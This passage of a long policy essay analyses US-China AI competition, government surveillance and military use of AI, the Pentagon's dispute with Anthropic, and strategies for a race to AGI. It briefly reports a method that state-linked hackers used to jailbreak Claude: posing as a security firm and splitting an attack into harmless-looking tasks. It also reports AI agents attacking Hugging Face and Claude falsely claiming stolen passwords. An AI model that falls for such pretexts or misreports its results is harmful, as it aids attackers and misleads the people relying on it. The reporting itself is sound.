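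The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, which makes official statements harder to interpret. An American official who says that the two countries will discuss SI may mean only existing chatbots and drones.

### American statements

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024 the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations, and the commission also wanted the Pentagon to support the project. The commission can only advise, so its proposal is good evidence of what some influential people in Washington wanted but much weaker evidence of what the government decided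 to do.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in AI. Its stated aim is for the United States to have the largest AI industry, which would let it set technical standards and bring it economic and military benefits. The plan proposes fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. It does not make AGI a target. Dominance in AI is also different from dominance over other countries, although a government that wants military benefits from AI presumably wants some power over its rivals.

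President Trump's statements are more sweeping. In September 2026 he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. The same month he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint (2026). In November he ranked the United States first and China second and added that "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). He does not explain in any of these remarks what winning means or what the winner would then do to everyone else.

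Trump's position on safety rules changed within two months. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 20 November he told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details and was under pressure at home over a series of technology outages.

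### American conduct

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a court could not enforce it.

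The accord shows that the government is content to leave the most advanced AI in private hands. By contrast, the army ran the original Manhattan Project, and the government owned what it produced. The accord provides little evidence about whether the government is racing, because outside auditors might slow a company down but the company can ignore them.

Export policy is more revealing because it costs American companies money. Training and running AGI would take enormous numbers of advanced chips, so a government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to stop its rival from buying any. The Biden administration took a step toward this in October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

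The Trump administration has tightened some controls and relaxed others. It lets Chinese companies buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, if they have a licence. Trump told Fox News in November that he might also allow sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. A few days later he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own.

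On 16 November, the Commerce Department tried to close a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. But Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and when reporters asked about divisions in his administration, he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

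Senior American officials publicly disagree about how much it matters if China gets American chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favours selling them to China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, is more hawkish and has complained that Lutnick's department took too long to restrict certain Nvidia chips.

This policy has at least three possible explanations. Officials may not believe that a few months' lead in AI will be decisive. They may believe it but sell weaker chips to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, which would make the sales part of the race. Or they may care about the race and also about Nvidia's profits, trade and good relations with Xi, and settle each dispute as it comes up. The third explanation fits the events best, since the policy has changed with the president's travel plans. It is also hard to reconcile with a government that will do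 anything to reach superintelligence first.

Trump has also threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, saying China would take them all. Such penalties would affect allies as well as China, since they would apply to data centres in friendly countries. They would also rule out Patell and Guest's idea of reassuring rivals by keeping many American chips abroad.

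### Chinese statements

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal is almost as broad as the American one, and China set it five years before the 2022 chip controls.

Xi usually presents AI as something for countries to manage together. At a national AI conference in July 2026, he called for AI to remain "always under human control". He also urged countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", which Mint describes as a veiled jab at the American chip controls. Xi may sincerely want both, but China is behind and cannot buy the best chips, so it would benefit from them even if it planned to dominate everyone later.

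Other Chinese officials describe AI as a contest. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in state media that AI was the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He warned that AI could threaten Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited it. The next day, a foreign ministry spokesman called American proposals to slow down AI "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook.

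Chen's article is some of the best public evidence about whom a Chinese AGI would serve. He lists Party rule among the things to protect, which makes the regime's survival part of national security. An AI that served national security in this sense would serve a narrow aim, helping the Party stay in power whether or not Chinese citizens wanted it to. It doesn't follow that China would use AGI to rule other countries, since a regime that is ruthless at home can still be cautious abroad. Chen also runs an intelligence service, so it is his job to look for threats.

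Chinese regulators also write about loss of control. The 2025 version of the official AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, acquire resources and copy itself without human help, and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 version, which the regulator published the day after Chen's article, adds that AI is increasingly capable of deception. So Chinese officials know about the danger of misaligned AI, but they have not treated it as a reason to slow down.

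### Chinese conduct

Chinese policy focuses on spreading AI through the economy and making the country less dependent on foreign suppliers. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI itself. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* is consistent with this testimony, and describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress because of Beijing's priorities and the industry's constraints. Those constraints make the evidence ambiguous, because a government that can't get enough chips to train the largest models might emphasise adoption either by preference or because it has no choice.

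AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s and are trying to build their own supply chain. If China were desperate to reach AGI as soon as possible, its companies should be buying every chip they can get, so this suggests that China is giving up some speed now for independence later. But Bessent was defending his government's chip policy when he said it. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) also cites the review commission as saying that China's military is actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, which are better than the H200. Some of the low demand for H200s may just be a preference for chips that China isn't allowed to buy.

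Some Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.AI, told his employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the "Touch High Project". Research of this kind could start an intelligence explosion, if one is possible. Tang also promised to spend billions of dollars on what he called "extreme safety governance", which includes research into how AI makes decisions.

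A company's ambition is not necessarily its government's policy. American companies said they wanted AGI long before officials in Washington took the idea seriously. But China's government has a lot of influence over its companies, and it has used that influence to help close at least one gap with the United States. When Anthropic built Mythos, a model that can find security flaws automatically, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August, Z.AI said it had built a model that did.

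Chinese companies also release many of their models for anyone to download, which would be strange if the government expected one secret system to give it control of the world. A joint report by congressional committees, including the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), finds that China uses state policy and capital to distribute these models so that other countries will depend on them. It also finds that China has begun to charge for what was free. In their foreword, the committees' chairmen compare this to Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress paid to remove it.

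The committees' report supports the view that China wants power through AI, but the power it describes comes from people depending on Chinese models, not from reaching superintelligence first. A hospital that depends on a Chinese model may be exposed to spying or higher prices, but it can still switch to another supplier. The committees also find that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If so, China is some way from being able to reach superintelligence first on its own.

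### Whether American companies invented the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors argue that people in the American technology industry largely built the story of an AI race with China, and that they often benefited from it. One of the co-authors describes their research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On this account, American fears of losing date from China's 2017 plan, and companies quickly found uses for them:

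- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors.
- Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, used the threat of China to argue for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.
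- In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more AI spending and tighter chip controls. People who had worked on these ideas later joined the Biden administration.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund mostly buys shares in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

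Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, senior Biden officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it could gain lasting dominance. Slowing China down became a central aim of their AI policy. If this is right, part of the American government saw itself as racing to AGI, and it got many of its ideas from companies and think tanks linked to them.

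Financial interest doesn't show that a warning is false. Palantir would profit from a contest with China whether or not the contest was real, and Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China believe what they say. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder has supported two of the organisations it describes as shaping Biden's policy, so the writer is partly criticising people who share her funding.

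American officials who see a real contest can point to Chinese conduct. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a chapter to what the commission calls China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to trained models. According to Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, the commission also accuses Beijing of continuing cyber operations against American infrastructure and AI-assisted propaganda aimed at the American public, even while Trump and Xi were holding summits. If these accusations are correct, American companies did not invent China's hostility. But the commission's job is to look for dangers in China's behaviour, and it has no equivalent duty to report when China holds back.

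The two sides are partly arguing about different races. There is strong evidence that the United States and China are competing for leadership in AI, and Chen's description of AI as the main battleground would be hard to explain if people in California had made the competition up. But there is only weak evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. In the United States, several companies are trying to build superintelligence with the government's encouragement, and officials disagree about how far to go to keep China from doing the same. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues are therefore most convincing when they criticise people who treat China's wish to lead in AI as proof that it is racing to build AGI.

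### How belief in a race could create one

A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing can cause the rival to start. In the trust dilemma calculated earlier from the model by Abraham and colleagues, with a cost of 30, each country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose both governments start with an estimate of 85 per cent, so neither accelerates. A company executive then persuades one government that its rival has a secret AGI project, and its estimate falls to 70 per cent, so it accelerates. The rival sees this, lowers its own estimate and accelerates too. The first government now has evidence that its rival is racing, and it may never find out that the executive was wrong.

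The same false report would have changed nothing if the governments had been more afraid of the technology. If they put the harm at 240, each should hold back as long as it thinks the other is more than 10 per cent likely to hold back. Talk of a race is therefore most dangerous when governments think the advantage of accelerating is almost as large as the harm.

The response to Anthropic's Mythos model looks like a small real example of a security dilemma. Anthropic withheld the model from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's government was alarmed that an American company had such a tool and pushed its own companies to build one. By November, Bessent was arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.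 Each side could regard its own steps as defensive. However, China might have wanted the same tool even if no American company had built one first.

Chip controls may have had a similar effect. They gave Beijing a good reason to build its own chip industry, and the review commission now treats that attempt as a threat. However, China had set a goal of leading in AI before they began, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy rather than causing it.

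Governments still should not ignore evidence of a race. Officials can help start a race by exaggerating the danger, or lose one that has already begun by dismissing it. The best protection against both mistakes is reliable information about what the other side is doing.

### What the two governments have agreed

In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more happened until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start official talks on AI. Bessent said one purpose of the talks was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Such actors threaten both governments, which makes the subject easier for them to discuss.

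They went further when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also promised a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but described the talks as being about AI risks and benefits, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Trump's name for the dialogue therefore doesn't show that China has agreed to discuss superintelligence as researchers use the word.

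To use an incident channel, the governments first need to know when an incident has happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. A warning about such an agent would reveal some of what it can do, so a government might hesitate to send one, especially during a crisis. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

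Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thinks the present relationship may allow little more than these results. America is ahead, he says, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China might be more willing to accept limits on everyone if it had no hope of catching up, and America might be more willing to offer them if it felt secure in its lead.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the new dialogue had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, which reported the speech's main points in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing test methods could make both countries' systems safer without revealing how to build them. In the same speech, he warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their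 differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second version is much weaker, because it would let a general order an attack and leave a machine to choose every target.

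No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. That could apply to weapons, but it doesn't mention them. An agreement that exists only in one side's television interview is hard to enforce, because the other side can honestly say it remembers something different.

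Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent more or less confirms this by saying that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement. Doing both is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited some weapons while competing over others. But so far the two governments have agreed to warn each other and keep talking, and nothing they have announced would slow AI development in either country. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

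### What official statements cannot show

The lack of a public Chinese or American project to build superintelligence is weak evidence that no secret one exists. In 1944, no published American policy document disclosed the atomic bomb project, although a huge one was under way. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its biological weapons programme.

The lack of public signs of a secret AGI project is some evidence that none exists. Such a project would need chips, electricity and a large number of skilled researchers, many of whom would have to stop publishing and leave well-known companies. Katzke and Futerman think rivals would notice. China's chip shortage makes a large hidden project even harder there, because it would take chips from companies that already complain of having too few. A government could more easily hide a project's purpose than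 the project itself, for instance by secretly directing a private company's research in publicly known data centres.

Public statements are an even worse guide to what a government would do once it was ahead. China currently has an interest in rules that restrain the leader, and the United States has an interest in keeping its lead, so what each says now may reflect its position more than its character. If China took the lead, Xi's successors could decide that joint control was no longer necessary, and an American president might adopt the arguments in Xi's July speech.

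The leaders will also change. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office, and on many forecasts AGI will arrive after he leaves.

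## How governments use AI now

How governments use AI today is some evidence of the aims they would pursue with AGI. Most of the worrying uses predate AI. Governments have long watched their citizens, censored books and chosen bombing targets, and AI lets them do these things with fewer people.

### Watching people and censoring answers

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned several ChatGPT accounts that seemed to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, were travelling. OpenAI did not show that anyone had built the system, and the link to the government is its own judgement. But the proposal would fit existing practice. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang,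 where most of China's Uyghurs live, and found that it flagged people for ordinary behaviour such as using too much electricity.

China also controls what its chatbots tell people. Rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Technical guidance from 2024 calls for companies to test each model on at least 500 questions it should refuse to answer, with a refusal rate of at least 95 per cent. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 per cent. Some of that gap may come from training on an internet the government had already censored, but the guidance leaves little doubt that officials want refusals.

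Democratic governments also try to influence what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which leaves officials to decide what counts as neutral. The order is much weaker than the Chinese rules because it applies only to models the government buys.

### Spying and fighting

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers got around Claude's safety training by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people made perhaps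 four to six important decisions in each campaign.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic did not publish its evidence that China was responsible, or the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the same group. Some security researchers doubted that the attack was as automated as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it may benefit if people believe that attackers already use AI this well. But Anthropic admits in the report that its own product, Claude, did the hacking and sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work.

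The best-documented military case is the US armed forces' use of Claude in the conflict with Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC article, reports that Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main system for organising intelligence. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which also relies on the BBC, analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other models then helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for commanders.

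The US military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict and says that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Making the final decision could mean studying one target for an hour or quickly approving a long list. The BBC's sources, many of them anonymous, don't make clear which happened.

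Anthropic could catch the GTG-1002 hackers because they used its commercial service, which it monitors. The company could not see what the American military did with Claude.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and kills people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of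 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that surveillance law didn't account for AI, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. For example, an agency could lawfully buy millions of records of people's movements and use AI to combine them into a profile of almost anyone. The restrictions on these uses were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not read the department's instructions to Claude, change the model after delivery or switch it off.

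On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. It would be inconsistent to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

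Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth went further and said that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed on 3 March. The next morning the department's negotiator emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here". Several agencies later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

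### How the courts ruled

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of a court managing military AI during a war.

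The final rulings also reached opposite conclusions. The table draws on Lin's order and on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can be a supply chain risk under the law** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What that party might do to a system** | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
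| **Was the government punishing Anthropic for its views?** | Yes | No, the cause was a contract dispute |
| **Did Anthropic get a fair process?** | No | Yes, because a hearing afterwards was enough |
| **Winner** | Anthropic, on most claims | The department, by two judges to one |

The courts ruled differently partly because the two laws are worded differently. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had not acted in bad faith, but held that the law it was applying did not require bad faith. The courts disagreed more directly about the government's motives. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and that the department had complained in its written justification about the company's hostility in the press. The appeals judges noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the department acted only when the company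 refused its terms.

In October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after its own deadline. The BBC's sources said it had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast move to other AI models adapted for military use.

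The case is not over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Relations may be improving, since TVN24 reports that Trump met Amodei twice in one week in the autumn.

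### Who should set the limits

The government has a reasonable argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, argues that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of AI they depend on. A department official said Anthropic had suggested that the military could phone for permission to make an exception to one of its limits, a step nobody would want to take during a missile attack.

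The department could also simply have bought from another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier, but objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice. A government that respected outside limits in general but disliked these could have let the contract end.

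The department seems to tolerate similar limits from OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its defence contracts don't allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the department may care less about the limits than about who interprets them. But the wording matters a great deal, because a contract that bans only surveillance that is already illegal adds no protection beyond the law. Amodei told his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's new deal were "safety theater".

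The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans or let machines choose whom to kill, since an official could object to a supplier's veto on principle without planning to do either. The dispute is much better evidence of how a government may treat outside restrictions on AI it considers important.

The Washington ruling also affects proposals to build AI that refuses harmful orders. The court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to do certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the judges for relying on Anthropic's potential to influence the model through training and updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with a delivered model. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now designate any contractor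 a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked. If the ruling stands, a company that trains an AI to put constitutional principles above a president's instructions risks losing its government customers.

### Uses that help people

Governments also use AI in ways that few people would object to. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in the public breast-screening programme, AI-assisted screening found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual method, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, up to four weeks ahead, which helps them avoid planting too early and losing their seed.

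A list of scandals would leave out the ways governments use AI without abusing it. If governments used AI in 1,000 ways, 100 of them abusive, and journalists reported half of the abuses but only 2 per cent of the other uses, they would publish 50 stories about abuse and 18 about other uses. About 74 per cent of the stories would be about abuse, although only 10 per cent of the uses were abusive. Coverage can also understate abuse, because officials hide abuses and publicize beneficial uses, such as those in hospitals.

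The available cases also reveal more about open societies than about closed ones. We know a lot about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because the company could sue, a judge could demand the department's records and journalists could report them. No Chinese company has fought a public case like this against the army, but that doesn't mean Chinese companies never object, let alone that the army accepts their limits. The Uyghur proposal came to light because its author used an American chatbot, and OpenAI would have found nothing from colleagues who used a Chinese one.

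### From present uses to AGI

How a government uses AI now is weaker evidence of what it would do with AGI if restrained governments use AI the same way. Suppose half of all governments would pursue narrow aims with AGI, and 90 per cent of those already use AI in some worrying way. If 60 per cent of the other governments also use AI that way, then learning that a government does so raises the chance that it would pursue narrow aims with AGI only from 50 to 60 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the others do so, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

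Espionage and military targeting are closer to the first case. Most powerful states spy and plan for war, including those that treat their citizens well, so their use of AI for these purposes is weak evidence about their aims. A system for tracking an ethnic minority is closer to the second case, because restrained governments rarely want one. It is some of the strongest evidence here that a government's aims are narrow, though only its domestic aims.

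All these governments also have rivals that can retaliate, and none has AI that can replace most of its people. Their behavior now therefore doesn't show whether a state that had won the race would treat people better or worse. Even helpful uses of AI don't show whether a government cares about the people it helps. India's government has reasons to help farmers either way, because they grow the country's food and vote in its elections.

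Some of the restraint in the American dispute came from the government's dependence on others. The Pentagon bargained with Anthropic for months because it wanted a model it could not build itself, and removing Claude took more than seven months after Hegseth's order. A government that owned an AGI able to write its own successor would have no supplier to bargain with.

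## Strategies of winning first, deterring rivals and agreeing to stop

Limits on what a government does with AGI probably have to be in place before it has AGI. Some writers want a democracy to win the race, others want rivals to deter each other by threatening sabotage, and others want states to agree not to build superintelligence yet. A good strategy would give states less reason to race and limit what a winner could do to everyone else. Doing one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, if two dictators agreed to build a superintelligence together and divide the world, they would end their race but leave everyone else at their mercy.

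### The case for a democratic winner

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wants America to win, partly to prevent a permanent dictatorship and partly because a large lead would allow time for safety work. If the United States were two years ahead during an intelligence explosion, it could stop for several months to work on alignment and still finish first, but with a two-month lead it could hardly stop at all. Once rivals could see that they had lost, he would have America offer to leave them alone and share the peaceful benefits if they accepted limits on superintelligence.

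Dario Amodei proposed something similar for a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The coalition would keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to become militarily superior. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off joining than competing. Amodei thought democracies had to act because he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself.

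By September 2026, Amodei had decided that AI progress was too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he cites AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wants independent evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He believes one or two extra years of alignment research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

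But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he would let companies in democracies slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows. To protect that lead, he backs chip restrictions, better defences against model theft, and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The case for a democratic winner depends on democracies being less likely than dictatorships to abuse power, so it can hold even if democracies sometimes do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dominant democracy would rule selfishly in 10 per cent of cases and a dominant dictatorship in 40 per cent. As before, selfish domination counts as a loss of 0.5 and an AI takeover as a loss of 0.9. If the democracy doesn't hurry, there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover. If no takeover happens, one of the two states comes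 to dominate, and 60 per cent of the time it is the democracy. The expected loss without hurrying is about 0.19. If hurrying raised the democracy's share of victories to 80 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss only if the chance of an AI takeover stayed below about 13 per cent.

Someone can therefore prefer a democratic winner and still think that racing to produce one is a mistake. *Against racing to AGI* makes a related distinction between racing out of national self-interest and racing for the sake of humanity. A country that claims it ought to race for humanity's sake also has to show that its victory would be much better for the world.

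### How much time a lead would buy

The American lead is now about six or seven months, shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that stopping all copying would extend it to only 13 or 14 months, and the United States can use its lead only once.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend America's lead partly to strengthen its position in negotiations. They also recommend faster work on technology for verifying agreements, without which that stronger position might achieve little. They are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

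A country can also have a lead that none of its companies can use to slow down. If two American companies are a month apart and both are seven months ahead of China, neither can stop for three months without falling behind the other. Amodei's call for companies to coordinate addresses this, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that he wants an exemption from competition law so that they can agree on limits. The government would have to grant the exemption, and a president who mainly wants to preserve the country's lead has little reason to give up some of that lead for safety.

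Winning first also requires the rival to wait. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which said that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Restricting chips makes a rival less likely to win, but it may not make it stop trying. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower with a 5 per cent chance of winning under a mutual pause races unless the cost of catastrophe is above about 3.9. According to the formulas, reducing that chance to 1 per cent raises the threshold slightly, to about 4.1, because a follower that is almost certain to lose gives up very little by racing.

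Aschenbrenner and Amodei can reply that their offer to share the benefits would give a rival less reason to race or attack, because coming second would still mean cheap medicine and secure borders. But the country making the offer would later be strong enough to break it, and Patell and Guest found no easy way for a state to prove in advance that it won't. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They think America's advantage is most useful for bargaining, and want the United States to use the threat of throttling China to get a deal that binds both sides.

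Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would face the alignment risks too, and that if they avoided those risks, they could still use AI to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard is more convincing when he asks, much as Fearon does, how a lead in models would turn into military domination.

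### Whether the winner would stay democratic

Aschenbrenner accepts that someone has to command a superintelligence, and he would rather it were a government with courts, elections and an established chain of command than the head of a company. Amodei worries more about abuse by the government. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January 2026 he supported new laws to protect civil liberties and a very cautious approach to autonomous weapons and surveillance. He wrote that there must be "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", even while "good" actors gained the power to restrain "bad" ones.

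Independent courts and free elections are real advantages, and the Chinese Communist Party faces neither. But they restrain a president only as long as soldiers and officials, or the AI that replaces them, act on what judges and voters decide. They also protect citizens much more than foreigners, as in 1840, when a free vote in the House of Commons did nothing to protect the Chinese from the First Opium War.

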